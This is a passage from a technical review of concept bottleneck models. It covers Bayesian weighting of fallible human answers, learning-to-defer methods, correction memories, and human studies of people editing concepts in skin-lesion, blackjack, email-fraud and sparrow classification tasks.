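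A correct answer can also fail because the list of concepts doesn't include what the person sees. In one version of the robot task, the researchers replaced "pointy feet" with six specific foot shapes, the only ones in the training pictures. Four in ten test robots had feet of some other shape. The correct answer to all six questions about their feet is "no", which leaves the CBM with no information about whether the feet are pointy. With every concept corrected, the CBM correctly classified 92% of the robots with foot shapes from the training pictures, but only 77% of the others.

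## Deciding when to ask a fallible person and how far to trust the answer

Developers who know roughly how often a person is right about a concept can use that figure to decide whether to ask and how much weight to give the answer. In an ordinary intervention, the user can change any concept, and the new value gets full weight regardless of how often the user is right.

### Weighing an answer instead of overwriting

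Suppose the detector gives "black wing" a probability of 0.9, and a birder who is right 80% of the time says the wing isn't black. Overwriting the detector's estimate with the birder's answer changes the 0.9 to 0 and discards what the detector inferred from the photograph. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, uses both the estimate and the answer.

In 100 cases like this one, the wing is black in 90, and the birder wrongly says "not black" in 18 of them. In the other ten, the birder correctly says "not black" eight times. The birder therefore gives this answer 26 times, and the wing is black in 18 of those cases:

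P(black, given the answer "not black") = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

The wing is still probably black, though less surely than before. If the birder had agreed with the detector, the probability would have risen to about 0.97. A second birder of the same skill who also said "not black" would lower the probability from 0.69 to 0.36, so it takes two such answers to overturn the prediction.

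This calculation requires the detector's probabilities to be calibrated. If only 70% of the wings it scores at 0.9 are black, the correct result is 0.37, and the birder's answer should have overridden the detector's.

The birder's mistakes must also be independent of the detector's, but often they aren't, because both look at the same photograph. Glare that makes a brown wing look black to the detector can fool a person too. If the birder recognises only half of the non-black wings that the detector has wrongly scored at 0.9, the answer "not black" should lower the probability only to 0.78. Showing the birder the model's prediction also makes their answers less independent. If users tend to agree with the prediction they see, their agreement is weak evidence, and their disagreement may deserve more weight than usual.

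A single accuracy figure can also mislead, because someone who always answers "absent" is usually right about a rare concept. The calculation above assumed the birder was equally accurate on black and non-black wings. In practice, a program would need a separate error rate for each.

### Letting either the model or the person answer

In 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced a simpler approach called learning to defer. The system learns from examples whether to use the model's answer or the person's in each case.

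Say that the model is right about a particular case with probability p and the person with probability q. Asking costs λ, measured in mistakes, so λ = 0.1 means that ten questions are as bad as one error. The expected cost is 1 − p if the model answers and λ + 1 − q if the person does. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

q > p + λ

This is the break-even comparison from the previous section, applied to one photograph at a time, with a penalty for asking. In the black-wing example, the system wouldn't ask the birder even if the penalty were zero. If the model could only guess whether a robot had knees, asking someone who was right 80% of the time would raise the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 80%, so it would be worth a penalty of up to 0.3.

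For a single yes-or-no answer, deferring can be as accurate as weighing, because when the conditions for weighing hold, the combined probability falls on the person's side of 0.5 only if the person is more reliable than the model on that case. Weighing is better when several people answer, or when the label predictor can make good use of a probability such as 0.69. Deferring has the advantage that the person's mistakes need not be independent of the model's. It only requires a good estimate of how often each is right on photographs like this one.

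### A "defer" output for every concept

*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) brought this method to CBMs. Each concept has its own classifier with three outputs: "absent", "present" and "defer". If "defer" scores highest, the person supplies the concept's value, which still overwrites the model's. Otherwise the system keeps the model's value. The label predictor takes the resulting mix of human and model values and has its own "defer" output, so the person may supply the label too.

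Ideally, training would minimise the multivariate zero-one loss, which adds up the following terms for every concept and for the label:

[model answers] × [model is wrong] + [model defers] × (λ + [person is wrong])

Each square bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. Minimising this loss directly is intractable, so Pugnana and colleagues train with a smoother substitute. When λ is 0, it is

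−log P(true value) − [person is right] × log P(defer)

Each training example raises the output for the true value, and raises "defer" only if the person got that example right. Suppose the concept "black wing" is present in 90% of similar photographs, and the person labels 80% of them correctly. The loss is then lowest when "present", "absent" and "defer" are in the ratio 0.9 : 0.1 : 0.8, or 0.50, 0.06 and 0.44 when scaled to sum to 1. "Present" is highest, so the model answers. If the concept were present in half the photographs, the ratio would be 0.5 : 0.5 : 0.8, and the model would ask the person because "defer" would be highest.

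For larger λ, the loss gives less weight to the "defer" term and pushes up the other outputs whenever the person was wrong. "Defer" is then the highest output exactly when q > p + λ.

The paper's main theorem is that the substitute loss is *consistent*, meaning that any parameters that minimise it also minimise the zero-one loss. The proof adds up separate losses, so each must depend only on its own parameters. This rules out joint training, in which the label loss also changes the concept classifiers, and concept classifiers that share layers, as they usually do in image models. Pugnana and colleagues therefore train a shared image encoder first, freeze it, and then train a separate small network for each concept on its output.

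Consistency concerns the best possible parameters, which training may not find. In a test on synthetic data with λ = 0 and a person who made no mistakes, the model should have deferred every concept. It did so when trained with the asymmetric softmax version of the loss, which the researchers used for their main results. With the ordinary cross-entropy version, which is also consistent in theory, the model still predicted about a quarter of the concept values itself.

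The zero-one loss is also a questionable goal for a CBM because it counts every mistake equally, so a wrong eye colour is as bad as a wrong species even if the eye colour has no effect on the prediction. The model may therefore ask about concepts that can't change the label, whereas the program in the robot benchmark looked for answers that probably would. The loss also penalises every question equally, whether it is about the species or the wing colour. Pugnana and colleagues acknowledge that this uniform penalty might be impractical, since concepts should be easier for people to provide than labels.

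### What deferring gained

The experiments on synthetic data used simulated people who were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. The table shows the results when asking them about concepts carried no penalty but the model had to predict the label itself. *Coverage* is the share of concept values that the model supplied.

| Person's accuracy | Concept coverage | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
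| 100% | 0% | 100% | 90.9% |
| 80% | 42.0% | 87.9% | 82.1% |
| 60% | 96.9% | 82.9% | 82.9% |

Without human answers, concept accuracy was about 84% and label accuracy about 83%. By asking the 80% person about only some concepts (middle row), the system achieved higher concept accuracy than either it or the person could alone. With the 60% person, it learned to ask almost nothing, which avoided most of the harm of overwriting all its predictions with that person's answers.

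The 80% person's answers improved concept accuracy but not label accuracy. They removed only about a quarter of the concept errors. Removing all of them raised label accuracy by about eight points, so one might expect a gain of only two points here. In a test set of 200 examples, that is four examples, a gain that could easily go unnoticed.

The model's choices closely follow the rule q > p + λ. On a yes-or-no concept, the model can be right at least half the time, so it should stop asking a perfect person when λ reaches 0.5, a person who is 80% accurate at 0.3, and a person who is 60% accurate at 0.1. In the experiment, concept coverage reached almost 100% at or slightly before each of these values.

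When the model could also ask for the label, and the person always knew it, accuracy with no penalty for asking (λ = 0) was 100%. This was the person's own accuracy, because the model deferred every label. At λ = 0.1, with perfect answers on concepts as well, the model predicted 65% of the labels itself and overall accuracy was 98.0%. When the person was right about only 80% of the concepts, the model predicted 74% of the labels and accuracy fell to 90.1%. In another test, where the person was perfect on concepts but only 80% accurate on labels, the model predicted 92% of the labels itself even with no penalty for asking.

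The only real human answers in the study come from CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 photographs in ten classes, such as cats and deer, that people had classified. Pugnana and colleagues added 16 concepts, which do not fully separate the classes. They had no human answers for the concepts, so they assumed that people would get them all right. (The captions of two figures mix up which answers were perfect in this test and in the one on birds, but the descriptions of the data are clear.)

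At λ = 0, accuracy on CIFAR-10H was 98.4%, and the model predicted 81.6% of the labels itself. Accuracy was 91.9% when the model could ask only for the class, and 90.7% when it could ask only about concepts. At λ = 0.5, when the penalty for asking was too high for asking to be useful, accuracy was about 83%. The real answers clearly helped, but they were recorded class names, and no one corrected a concept.

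The CUB experiment reversed the assumptions, so the person could be wrong about concepts but always knew the species. A program simulated the concept answers by drawing them at random based on the annotators' certainty marks, following a procedure from Collins and colleagues. The model asked the person for the species of nearly every bird at λ = 0.05 or below, and named 74.6% of the birds itself at λ = 0.1. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 94.9%. For λ above 0.05, a version that couldn't ask about concepts did about equally well on species, and Pugnana and colleagues conclude that asking a person who might be wrong about concepts brought no advantage here.

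They also show a case in which it did help. For a photograph of a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow, the model selected five of the 112 concepts to query. Some of the answers were wrong, but together they corrected the species prediction. The queries concerned underparts partly behind grass, a bill with an unclear shape and a back that was barely visible. A real birder might have been less helpful than the simulated one, because they couldn't have seen the back either.

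### Combining two opinions about the label

If the person knows the species and can give it as easily as a concept, asking for the species is the obvious choice. In *DeCoDe*, He, Zou and colleagues (2025) built a system in which the person gives only the label. The system uses the concepts to choose between three modes: the model decides, the person decides, or a small network combines the model's class scores with the person's label. The third mode is closer to weighing than to overwriting, because the network learns from examples how much each input should count.

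To train the part that chooses, He and colleagues label each training example with the mode it should have used. The target is "model" if the model was right, and "person" if the model was wrong and the person was right. All other examples get the target "both", so the system learns to combine opinions on the cases where neither was right. This seems an odd way to find the cases that most need a joint decision, although two wrong answers can contain useful clues. The researchers also describe a softer version of the targets, based on a penalty for each mode.

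The DeCoDe experiments used bird, skin and face images, with simulated people whose labels were wrong 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. On the faces, DeCoDe was the only method that kept improving as people took part in more cases, while the ordinary deferral methods levelled off or got worse. The face model got 90.7% of concepts right but only 35.3% of labels, so even an unreliable person could add a lot. On the birds, when 10% of people's labels were wrong and they took part in few cases, DeCoDe did slightly worse than one of the older methods.

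Random mistakes would make it unusually easy for the combining network to merge the person's answers with the model's. A program that replaces the correct species with any of the other 199 at random will almost never pick the same wrong species as the model, so when the two agree, they are almost certainly right. A real birder is more likely to confuse the same similar sparrows that the model does, which makes agreement much weaker evidence. Tests with such a birder could show whether the network still relies on the person's answers in the right cases.

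He et al. also tried choosing the mode directly from the image, using simulated people who were 70% accurate on birds. This worked slightly better when people took part in few cases, but choosing from concepts was more stable and more accurate overall as they took part in more. Choosing from concepts also lets a user see what influenced the choice. Correcting a concept could therefore change whether the system asks for help, as well as what it predicts.

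### Less expert, but never wrong

Some systems are already adjusted by hand for a user's expertise. ElephantBook, a platform for identifying individual elephants, ranks possible matches by combining a neural network's ranking with one based on an expert's description. The relative weight of the two rankings needs adjusting for each user.

Balloli, Beery and Bondi-Kelly (2024), in *Are They the Same Picture?*, wanted to avoid that adjustment. Their model, CHAIR, turns the concept values into a vector and adds it to the image's embedding, the list of numbers the system uses to find similar images. When a user corrects a concept, the embedding changes, and so do the retrieved images. The correction shifts the original embedding without replacing it.

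To prepare the model for users with different levels of expertise, they corrected a random share of the concepts in each round of training. This improved recall, the share of searches in which the right species appears in the first k results, by 5% to 25% when users corrected up to 80% of the concepts. With every concept corrected, recall was almost perfect for the first ten results. Corrections to the search image also helped when no one had corrected the images in the collection.

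In these tests, a less expert user corrects fewer concepts, and every correction uses the true value. This is a fair model of a careful beginner who skips difficult questions, but not of one who confidently mistakes buff for brown. ElephantBook's weight can reduce the influence of a poor description. CHAIR has no input for the user's reliability, so it treats an expert and a beginner alike if they enter the same value.

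The near-perfect result is partly due to Balloli and colleagues' use of CUB's species-level labels. With these labels, correcting all the concepts in both the search image and the collection gives matching birds identical descriptions.

### Corrections that the system uses again

In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023) add a memory to a CBM to reduce the effort of correcting the same mistake repeatedly. They call the result CB2M. The memory stores an encoding of each photograph that the model got wrong, along with any correction. If a new photograph's encoding is close enough to a stored one, CB2M applies the old correction automatically. The researchers set the distance limit as high as they can without reducing accuracy on the training data.

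For the bird test, they filled the memory with correct concept values for the test photographs, then tested the system on blurred and otherwise distorted copies of those photographs. Species accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7% on the copies that matched a stored mistake, and from 64.8% to 69.1% on the whole set. The copies stand in for similar photographs a user might encounter later, but two real photographs of the same species usually differ more than a photograph and its blurred copy.

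CB2M's memory can also help decide when to ask. If a new photograph is close to several past mistakes, the system flags it for a person. On the bird photographs, this found wrong predictions about as well as using the model's own confidence did (AUC of 0.848 versus 0.837). Correcting the flagged photographs achieved 75.5% of the largest possible gain in accuracy, compared with 70.1% for those chosen by confidence and 34.3% for those chosen at random. The flags are based only on where the model tends to fail, not on whether a person would do better.

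Steinmann and colleagues assume that people's corrections are right, and in their main experiments they simulated every correction from the true labels. They recognise that this assumption can fail, for example when users enter false values on purpose, but they leave protection against such users to future work. Honest mistakes could be more common and just as persistent. A wrong value in an ordinary CBM affects one prediction, but in CB2M a birder who wrongly reports a black wing could cause the same error on every similar photograph that follows.

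The distance limit offers little protection against this because the researchers set it using correct values. It limits how far a correction can spread but does not check whether the correction is right. Developers could test each new correction on similar photographs with known labels before storing it, or require a second person to confirm it. Either step would add back some of the work that the memory saves.

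### Learning one person's mistakes

Weighing and deferring both require data on how often the person is right. The deferring model needs the person's answer to every concept in every training photograph. CUB has 4,796 training photographs in the split that He and colleagues used, and 28 groups of concepts. One person would have to answer about 134,000 questions, which would take 187 hours at five seconds each. If many people share the work, the model learns about an average annotator, who may be quite unlike the birder who uses it.

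Estimating a few error rates to weigh a person's answers takes much less work, but still a fair amount. If someone gets 80 out of 100 test questions right, their true accuracy could plausibly be from about 72% to 88%. Asking 100 questions for each of CUB's 28 groups would take 2,800 questions, whereas the participants who gave probabilities for the CUB-S dataset answered 56 each.

The training data must also identify which answers were right. If the dataset's labels mark a correct report of a black tern's white underparts as wrong, a deferring model could learn not to defer to careful observers on the details they see best.

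Even good estimates of a person's errors are useful only while those errors stay much the same. The person in the synthetic experiments was 80% accurate on every concept and example, so the model had only one error rate to learn. A real person's accuracy can change with practice, tiredness or seeing the model's prediction. The researchers in the experiments above never trained a model on one person's mistakes and tested it with another's.

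Suppose a hospital's system expects a radiologist to be right 80% of the time, but a new radiologist is right only 60% of the time. When the detector gives a bone spur a probability of 0.9 and the new radiologist says there is none, the system will lower the probability to 0.69 when it should be 0.86. A model that defers to the radiologist based on the same expectation would hand over cases it gets right 70% of the time, and get back answers that are right only 60% of the time.

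Detecting such a change requires finding out later what the right answer was, for example from a biopsy or a second reading. Improvement is even harder to detect with a deferring model, because once the model stops asking about a concept, there are no new answers to show that the person has learned to recognise it. Occasionally asking a question that the rule would skip could reveal the improvement, but it would also create some unnecessary work and a few more wrong answers.

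## The first experiments in which people corrected the model themselves

In the deferral experiments, a program or a set of previously recorded answers stood in for the person, so nobody changed a concept and saw how the prediction changed. Very few researchers had let people do that by the end of 2025. The most detailed evidence comes from two experiments at Cardiff University, one with doctors looking at skin growths and one with volunteers playing blackjack. Two studies from 2023 came close to letting people make such corrections, and they help interpret the results.

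### Steering a reading list

*Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) describes a research paper recommender with a kind of concept bottleneck. The system infers a profile of concepts, such as "sentiment analysis", from 20–25 papers linked to a user's interests, and uses the profile to find more papers. The user can add, delete or rename concepts, and can also limit the recommendations to papers related to a concept or exclude those papers.

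Twenty computer science researchers tried it for up to 25 minutes each. They first edited their profiles, deleting about five concepts and adding about one on average. The system then produced a first list of recommendations. The researchers marked the papers they wanted to read and kept adjusting their profiles to improve the list. Three measures of how high the interesting papers ranked rose by 20% to 47%.

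This gain came mostly from steering the system rather than correcting it, because the researchers had already fixed its mistakes before they saw the first list. After that, each researcher selected or excluded a concept about seven times and added fewer than one, on average. A comparison system without concepts, which only let users exclude papers from their starting set, improved by 18% to 40%, and the two systems' gains did not differ significantly. Researchers are also the final authority on their own interests, so they can hardly enter a wrong value, whereas a radiologist can be wrong about a bone spur.

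### Which concepts people pick

Someone correcting a bird model has to decide which concept to change and what value to give it. *Selective Concept Models* (Barker, Collins and colleagues, 2023) studied a version of the first decision. Its model can identify a bird from any subset of CUB's 28 concept groups. The model receives the values of the chosen concepts, zeros for the rest, and a list of which concepts are in use, so it can tell a concept that is absent from the bird from one that was left out. When an algorithm chose the concepts for each photograph, accuracy was 76.1% with six groups, compared with 75.3% with all 28.

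They then asked 30 crowd workers to tick the concepts relevant to identifying the bird in each of 30 photographs. For any number of concepts, the model did worse with the workers' selections than with concepts picked at random. The workers often ticked shape and bill length, which the algorithm seldom chose. They rarely ticked nape colour, and some said they struggled to understand concepts like it.

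The participants never saw the model's concept predictions and could not tell which ones were mistaken, so the study doesn't show that people would correct the wrong concepts. Bill length may be uninformative for most birds but still need correcting in a particular photograph. Barker and colleagues did test corrections, but used an oracle that picked concepts at random.

### Doctors and card players

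*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, by Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, describes its two experiments as the first human studies of CBMs in a joint task. Each concept had a slider from 0 to 1, and the model's label updated immediately when a participant moved it. The experiments also form a chapter of Furby's doctoral thesis, *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), so the thesis is not independent evidence.

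In the skin experiment, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs from SkinCon. Each photograph showed either a malignant melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model predicted 22 of SkinCon's 48 concepts and used them to predict whether the growth was malignant. It was right on 88.5% of the test images but on only seven of the ten in the study, which left three errors to correct. All the doctors had sliders, and half also had saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a prediction.

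The blackjack experiment had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students. Each played one game alone and 14 with a model that suggested a move from a picture of the cards. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand, whether the hand had an ace counting as 11, and the dealer's first card. A published strategy guide defined the right move, so bad luck did not count against anyone.

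Furby and colleagues used two blackjack models. The accurate one got 99.8% of concepts and 98.9% of moves right. They trained the other on a deck in which the aces and sevens had a different design, then used it with ordinary cards. It still got 96.4% of concepts right, but only 81.3% of moves.

For each model, one group saw only the suggested move, a second also saw the concepts, a third had sliders as well, and a fourth had sliders and saliency maps. In total, 52 people could intervene.

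### Correcting, probing and undoing

Many people didn't use the sliders. Seven of the 12 doctors used them, making 93 changes on 32 of the 120 photographs they diagnosed between them. In blackjack, 23 of the 52 players with sliders made 243 changes. These changes affected 60 moves, roughly one in twenty of those for which sliders were available, judging from the standard errors in the paper.

Some changes were not corrections. A doctor might drag "ulcer" to 1 because the model missed an ulcer, but might also drag it to 0 and back to see whether the diagnosis depends on it.

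Furby and colleagues counted a change as an error correction if the person changed that concept only once for that image and set it to at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. They counted every other change as a "feature adjustment".

| | Skin model | Accurate blackjack model | Less accurate blackjack model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 93 | 84 | 159 |
| Error corrections | 48 | 11 | 72 |
| Feature adjustments | 45 | 73 | 87 |
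| Changes that altered the model's label | 14 | 13 | 16 |
| Changes later undone | 11 | 15 | 45 |

Players had almost nothing to fix with the accurate blackjack model, so it makes sense that 87% of their changes were adjustments. With the less accurate model, nearly half were corrections. The doctors with saliency maps made only 11 changes, all of them adjustments, and seem to have returned every slider they touched to about where it started.

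The rule is still only a guess at what the person intended. If a doctor switches "ulcer" off out of curiosity and forgets to restore it, the change counts as an "error correction". If a doctor thinks there is a 70% chance of an ulcer and sets the slider to 0.7, it counts as a "feature adjustment", although Collins and colleagues wanted models to accept this kind of soft answer. The rule also doesn't take the true value into account, so a change labelled an error correction may be wrong.

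Oracle tests don't include exploration, because the oracle can only enter the dataset's value. An exploratory change is useful if the person learns something from it, and that could only show up in their later decisions, perhaps several images on.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people learned from exploring. They changed fewer concepts as the experiments went on, but blackjack players kept making about two changes per move when the model had misread a concept. This suggests that they were still finding the errors after they had stopped experimenting, though the paper acknowledges that boredom would also reduce experimenting. When asked whether the explanations had helped them understand causality, doctors who had used the sliders gave an average rating of 3.33 out of 5, compared with 2.60 for the others. There were so few doctors that one or two unusually high ratings could produce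 that gap.

### Better concepts, much the same labels

People's changes mostly made the concept values more accurate. Furby and colleagues measured precision, the share of concepts marked "present" that really are present, and recall, the share of present concepts that the model marks "present". For the skin model and the less accurate blackjack model, both measures rose or stayed level. The accurate blackjack model already had 99.8% of its concepts right, so nearly any change would introduce an error. Its precision fell, while its recall dipped and then recovered after about four changes.

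The models' labels did not improve to match. After one to three changes, the skin model was about as accurate as it had been with none. The accurate blackjack model got slightly worse at first and then much worse, though with wide error bars. Only the less accurate blackjack model did as well as before or better. Where people intervened, they changed only two or three different concepts per image on average, so the right-hand ends of the paper's curves can't always support a conclusion.

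This result is very different from the 2020 oracle curve, where two corrections removed about a quarter of the error in grading knee X-rays. But the knee and skin tests used different images, concepts and models, so we can't attribute the difference to the doctors alone.

### Agreement as a measure of trust

Furby and colleagues reason that people who often give the same answer as the model probably trust it. In blackjack, people's moves matched the model's 86.7% of the time when they had changed a concept and 77.1% of the time when they hadn't (p = 0.041). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if changing concepts made no difference to agreement. On the skin images, doctors agreed with the model less often when they had made changes (p = 0.03).

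The two results appear to rest on different measures, which would explain why they look contradictory. The published percentages roughly reproduce the skin p-value if agreement means matching the model's first label. They reproduce the blackjack p-value only if agreement means matching any label the model displayed, whether before, during or after the changes.

| Agreement with | Skin, concepts changed | Skin, unchanged | Blackjack, concepts changed | Blackjack, unchanged |
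|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first label | 65.6% | 81.8% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| The last label | 65.6% | 81.8% | 83.3% | 77.1% |
| Any label displayed | 78.1% | 81.8% | 86.7% | 77.1% |

The last row favours people who use the sliders, because each new label gives them another chance to match. With only two possible diagnoses, a doctor who flips the label is certain to agree with one of the two labels. The middle row is a fairer measure. It shows that agreement in blackjack rose from 46 to 50 of the 60 moves where people changed concepts. Comparing that final rate with the rate on moves where nobody changed any concepts gives a p-value of about 0.13, which is weak evidence of any increase in trust.

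The skin result probably reflects when doctors used the sliders more than how the sliders affected them. The first label appears before anyone changes a concept, so changing one can't have lowered agreement with that label. Presumably the doctors intervened more often when the diagnosis looked wrong.

The paper also suggests that intervening helped the doctors calibrate their trust, since they agreed with the model 65.6% of the time, close to its 70% accuracy. But similar rates don't show that the doctors agreed with the model when it was right. Suppose the model is right on seven images out of ten, and two doctors each agree with it on seven. The first agrees on exactly the seven it got right, and so gets all ten right. The second agrees on the three it got wrong and on four it got right, and so gets only four right.

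In the accurate blackjack condition, the model is right 98.9% of the time, so agreeing with it is almost the same as playing well. An expert who never looked at the suggestions would seem to trust them completely. It is also hard to call higher agreement with this model "over-trust", as the paper does, because the players would have done better by copying every move.

Participants also reported after each decision whether the model's suggestion or its concepts had influenced them. These reports measure influence more directly, if people know what influenced them. The doctors said they gave the model little weight. A researcher could also ask participants for an answer before showing them the model's, and then see who switches.

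### Did people decide better?

Team accuracy was 78.6% (55 of 70) for the seven doctors who changed concepts and 78.0% (39 of 50) for the five who didn't (p = 0.46). One more mistake by the first group would have reversed the order. Accuracy was 81.7% for doctors with saliency maps and 75.0% for those without (p = 0.09). Neither difference was significant.

Both groups did better than the model's 70%, but no doctor worked without the model, so the experiment can't show whether the model helped them. The doctors also had no patient history and only one photograph per case, which made the task harder than it would be in a clinic.

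The blackjack results allow more comparisons:

| What the player had | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders as well, unused | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders as well, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders and saliency maps, sliders unused | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Sliders and saliency maps, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

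These subgroup figures are more reliable than the paper's summary figures, some of which must be wrong. The paper gives an overall accuracy of 83.3% for players who changed concepts, which is lower than the accuracy of each of the four groups included in that figure. It probably swapped this figure with the one for everyone else, 84.7%. The summary figures for the two models are just the figures for the groups that saw no concepts.

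People did better when they were shown the concepts, by 6.4 points with the accurate model and 3.3 points with the other (p = 0.042). Players who changed concepts did not do significantly better than all those who had no sliders (p = 0.27) or those who had sliders and ignored them (p = 0.195). Furby and colleagues used one-tailed tests for all of these comparisons, which look for a difference in one direction only. A two-tailed test would double the 0.042 to 0.084, and the paper reports about ten tests, so even the result for showing concepts is suggestive at best.

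With the less accurate model, players who used the sliders did 8.6 points better than those who ignored them, or 3.1 points better if they also had saliency maps. With the accurate model, they did no better or slightly worse, as one would expect if corrections help only when there are errors to correct. But players chose whether to use the sliders, and those who did may have been more motivated or better at blackjack to begin with.

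It would be safer to compare everyone who had sliders, whether or not they used them, with everyone who saw the same concepts without sliders. The paper doesn't test this, but its table shows that, with the accurate model, every group with sliders scored lower than the group without them, which scored 91.0%. The standard errors are two to six points, so this may be chance, but it doesn't suggest that sliders are harmless. Randomised studies in 2026 compared such groups directly.

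Everyone did better with a model than in the game without one, where accuracy was 74.4%. The game without a model always came first, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

Furby and colleagues also cite an image-labelling study from 2024 with a similar result. Its participants were right 73.57% of the time with fixed model predictions and 72.68% when they could tell the model which parts of the picture to look at. They often agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong.

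### Do people and the model weigh concepts differently?

Furby and colleagues attribute the failure of better concept values to produce better labels to misalignment, meaning that people change the concepts that matter to them, while the model's label depends on others. Consistent with this, only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes altered the diagnosis. The researchers also point to the bird experiment, in which the model did worse with the concepts people chose than with randomly chosen ones.

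In an earlier study, by contrast, participants removed concepts from a model after the kind of images it received had changed. Their choices worked better than random removal and only slightly worse than automatic methods, so people can sometimes tell which concepts a model should rely on.

Misalignment is a poor explanation for the drop in accuracy in blackjack. The strategy guide gives the best move for each combination of hand and dealer's card, and the accurate model had learned to apply the guide almost perfectly. A player with an unusual strategy might disagree with the recomputed move, but entering true values would be unlikely to make that move wrong. This model's accuracy probably fell because people entered false values.

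Most of the players' changes to the accurate model seem to have been experiments. On the accuracy curve, a player who asks "what if I had 12 instead of 16?" counts the same as one who misread their cards. Leaving out the feature adjustments, or scoring only the values that people settled on, would have shown how much of the decline came from curiosity. The dip and recovery in recall suggest that much of it did.

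Half-finished corrections may also have affected the results. If each possible total has its own slider, as the design suggests, changing a 16 to a 17 takes two movements, lowering the slider for 16 and raising the one for 17. Between those movements, the sliders show a hand worth both 16 and 17, or neither. Koh and colleagues avoided this problem in the bird task by having their oracle fill in a whole group of related concepts at once.

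The experiments found no significant gain in team accuracy, but they were also too small to distinguish no benefit from a useful one. The blackjack players who used the sliders changed concepts on fewer than three of about 24 moves each. Even if these changes had raised their accuracy on those moves by 20 points, their overall accuracy would have risen by only about two. The comparison with all other players needed a difference of around 3.5 points to reach significance. For the doctors, the required difference was about nine points.

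Misalignment remains possible for the skin model, but the fault may be simpler. The model might have responded poorly to correct values no matter who entered them. Several models in *Measuring What Matters* became less accurate when a program entered the correct values, and SkinCon's 22 general signs may not be enough to tell whether a growth is melanoma.

Two oracle tests on the same 32 photographs could distinguish between these explanations. In the first, a program would enter SkinCon's values for the concepts that the doctors changed. In the second, it would correct the same number of concepts but choose those with the most influence on the label. If only the second improved the diagnoses, the doctors were changing the wrong concepts, as the paper proposes. If neither did, the problem would be the model or its list of concepts. If the first improved them when the doctors' own corrections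 had not, the problem would be the values the doctors entered, or at least their disagreement with SkinCon's labels.

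## When live correction improves people's decisions

The skin and blackjack experiments were too small to show whether changing concepts helped people decide. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, by Bogani, Debole and colleagues, describes two much larger experiments, with 705 participants and 6,959 decisions in total. People classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate in one experiment and distinguished between two species of sparrow in the other.

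### Four levels of help

Bogani and colleagues recruited participants online through Prolific and randomly assigned each of them to one of four conditions:

- **No support.** The person saw only the email or photograph.
- **Label only.** The person also saw the model's predicted label.
- **Fixed concepts.** The person saw the label and six boxes, one per concept, coloured blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't.
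- **Editable concepts.** The person saw the same boxes and could click them to switch a concept on or off. The label then updated.

Each participant classified ten items, five from each class, and rated their confidence after each one. Participants did not find out whether their answers were right. For each person, a program drew eight items that the model had classified correctly and two that it had got wrong, so someone who copied all of the model's labels would have scored 80%.

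Three of the six concepts pointed to each class, and the instructions explained to both concept groups which concepts these were. The instructions also asked people in the editable group to adjust any box they disagreed with, even if they accepted the label.

The model was an independently trained CBM with a linear label predictor. Its concept values run from −1 (absent) to 1 (present), and the detector's own values usually fall in between. A click moves the value to the opposite extreme, and a second click restores the original. Suppose the detector has missed a Savannah sparrow's striped chest and given it −0.3, while the other five concepts together add 0.1 in favour of Savannah. If all the weights are 1, the total is −0.2 and the model predicts the other species. One click on "striped chest" raises the total to 1.1 and changes the label. A click can outweigh several weak detections, but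 a person who agrees with a weak detection cannot strengthen it.

### Emails with debatable concepts

Three of the email concepts indicated fraud ("problem alert", "time pressure" and "attachment interaction"), and three indicated a legitimate message ("update notification", "operational tone" and "reply request"). The researchers removed senders' addresses because no concept covered them. This made the comparison cleaner but removed a clue that a real user could have used to overrule the model.

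After exclusions, 363 people remained. Accuracy was 76% with no support, 81% with the label only, and 83% with either fixed or editable concepts. All three groups with a model did significantly better than the group without one, but they did not differ significantly from each other. (The p-values in this section are corrected for the number of comparisons, unless stated otherwise.)

Concepts seemed to help when the model's label was wrong. On those emails, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). People with no support did about as well as the fixed-concept group, so the concepts may only have stopped the wrong label from misleading people. The result depends on six emails, which were all the misclassified ones in the researchers' pool. With editable concepts, the advantage over the label alone was smaller and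 not significant.

People in the editable group made 6.87 changes on average over the ten emails. They changed 22% of the concept values that disagreed with the dataset's labels and 9% of those that agreed. If ten values in a hundred are wrong, these rates give about two corrections and eight new errors. Given the number of changes people made, at most about a fifth of the displayed values can have been wrong. Changes that contradicted the dataset must therefore have outnumbered corrections, so the paper's conclusion that people intervened mainly when the detection was wrong is true of the rates but not of the totals.

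Editing concepts did little to improve accuracy. People were right on 82% of the emails where they changed at least one concept and 83% of those where they changed none (p = 0.248).

### Sparrows with visible concepts

For the second study, Bogani and colleagues chose Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow from CUB. A warm-coloured eyebrow and chest and plain sides indicated Le Conte's, while a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest indicated Savannah. CUB's concept labels describe species rather than individual photographs, so the researchers used only photographs that showed all the relevant parts and checked the labels by hand. The final sample had 342 people.

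The table compares the two studies. The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers per wrong one. The odds ratio divides a group's odds by the odds for people who had no support, adjusting for differences between people and between items.

| Support | Emails: accuracy | Emails: odds ratio | Sparrows: accuracy | Sparrows: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 | 73% | 1 |
| Label only | 81% | 1.44 | 79% | 1.42 |
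| Fixed concepts | 83% | 1.75 | 82% | 1.85 |
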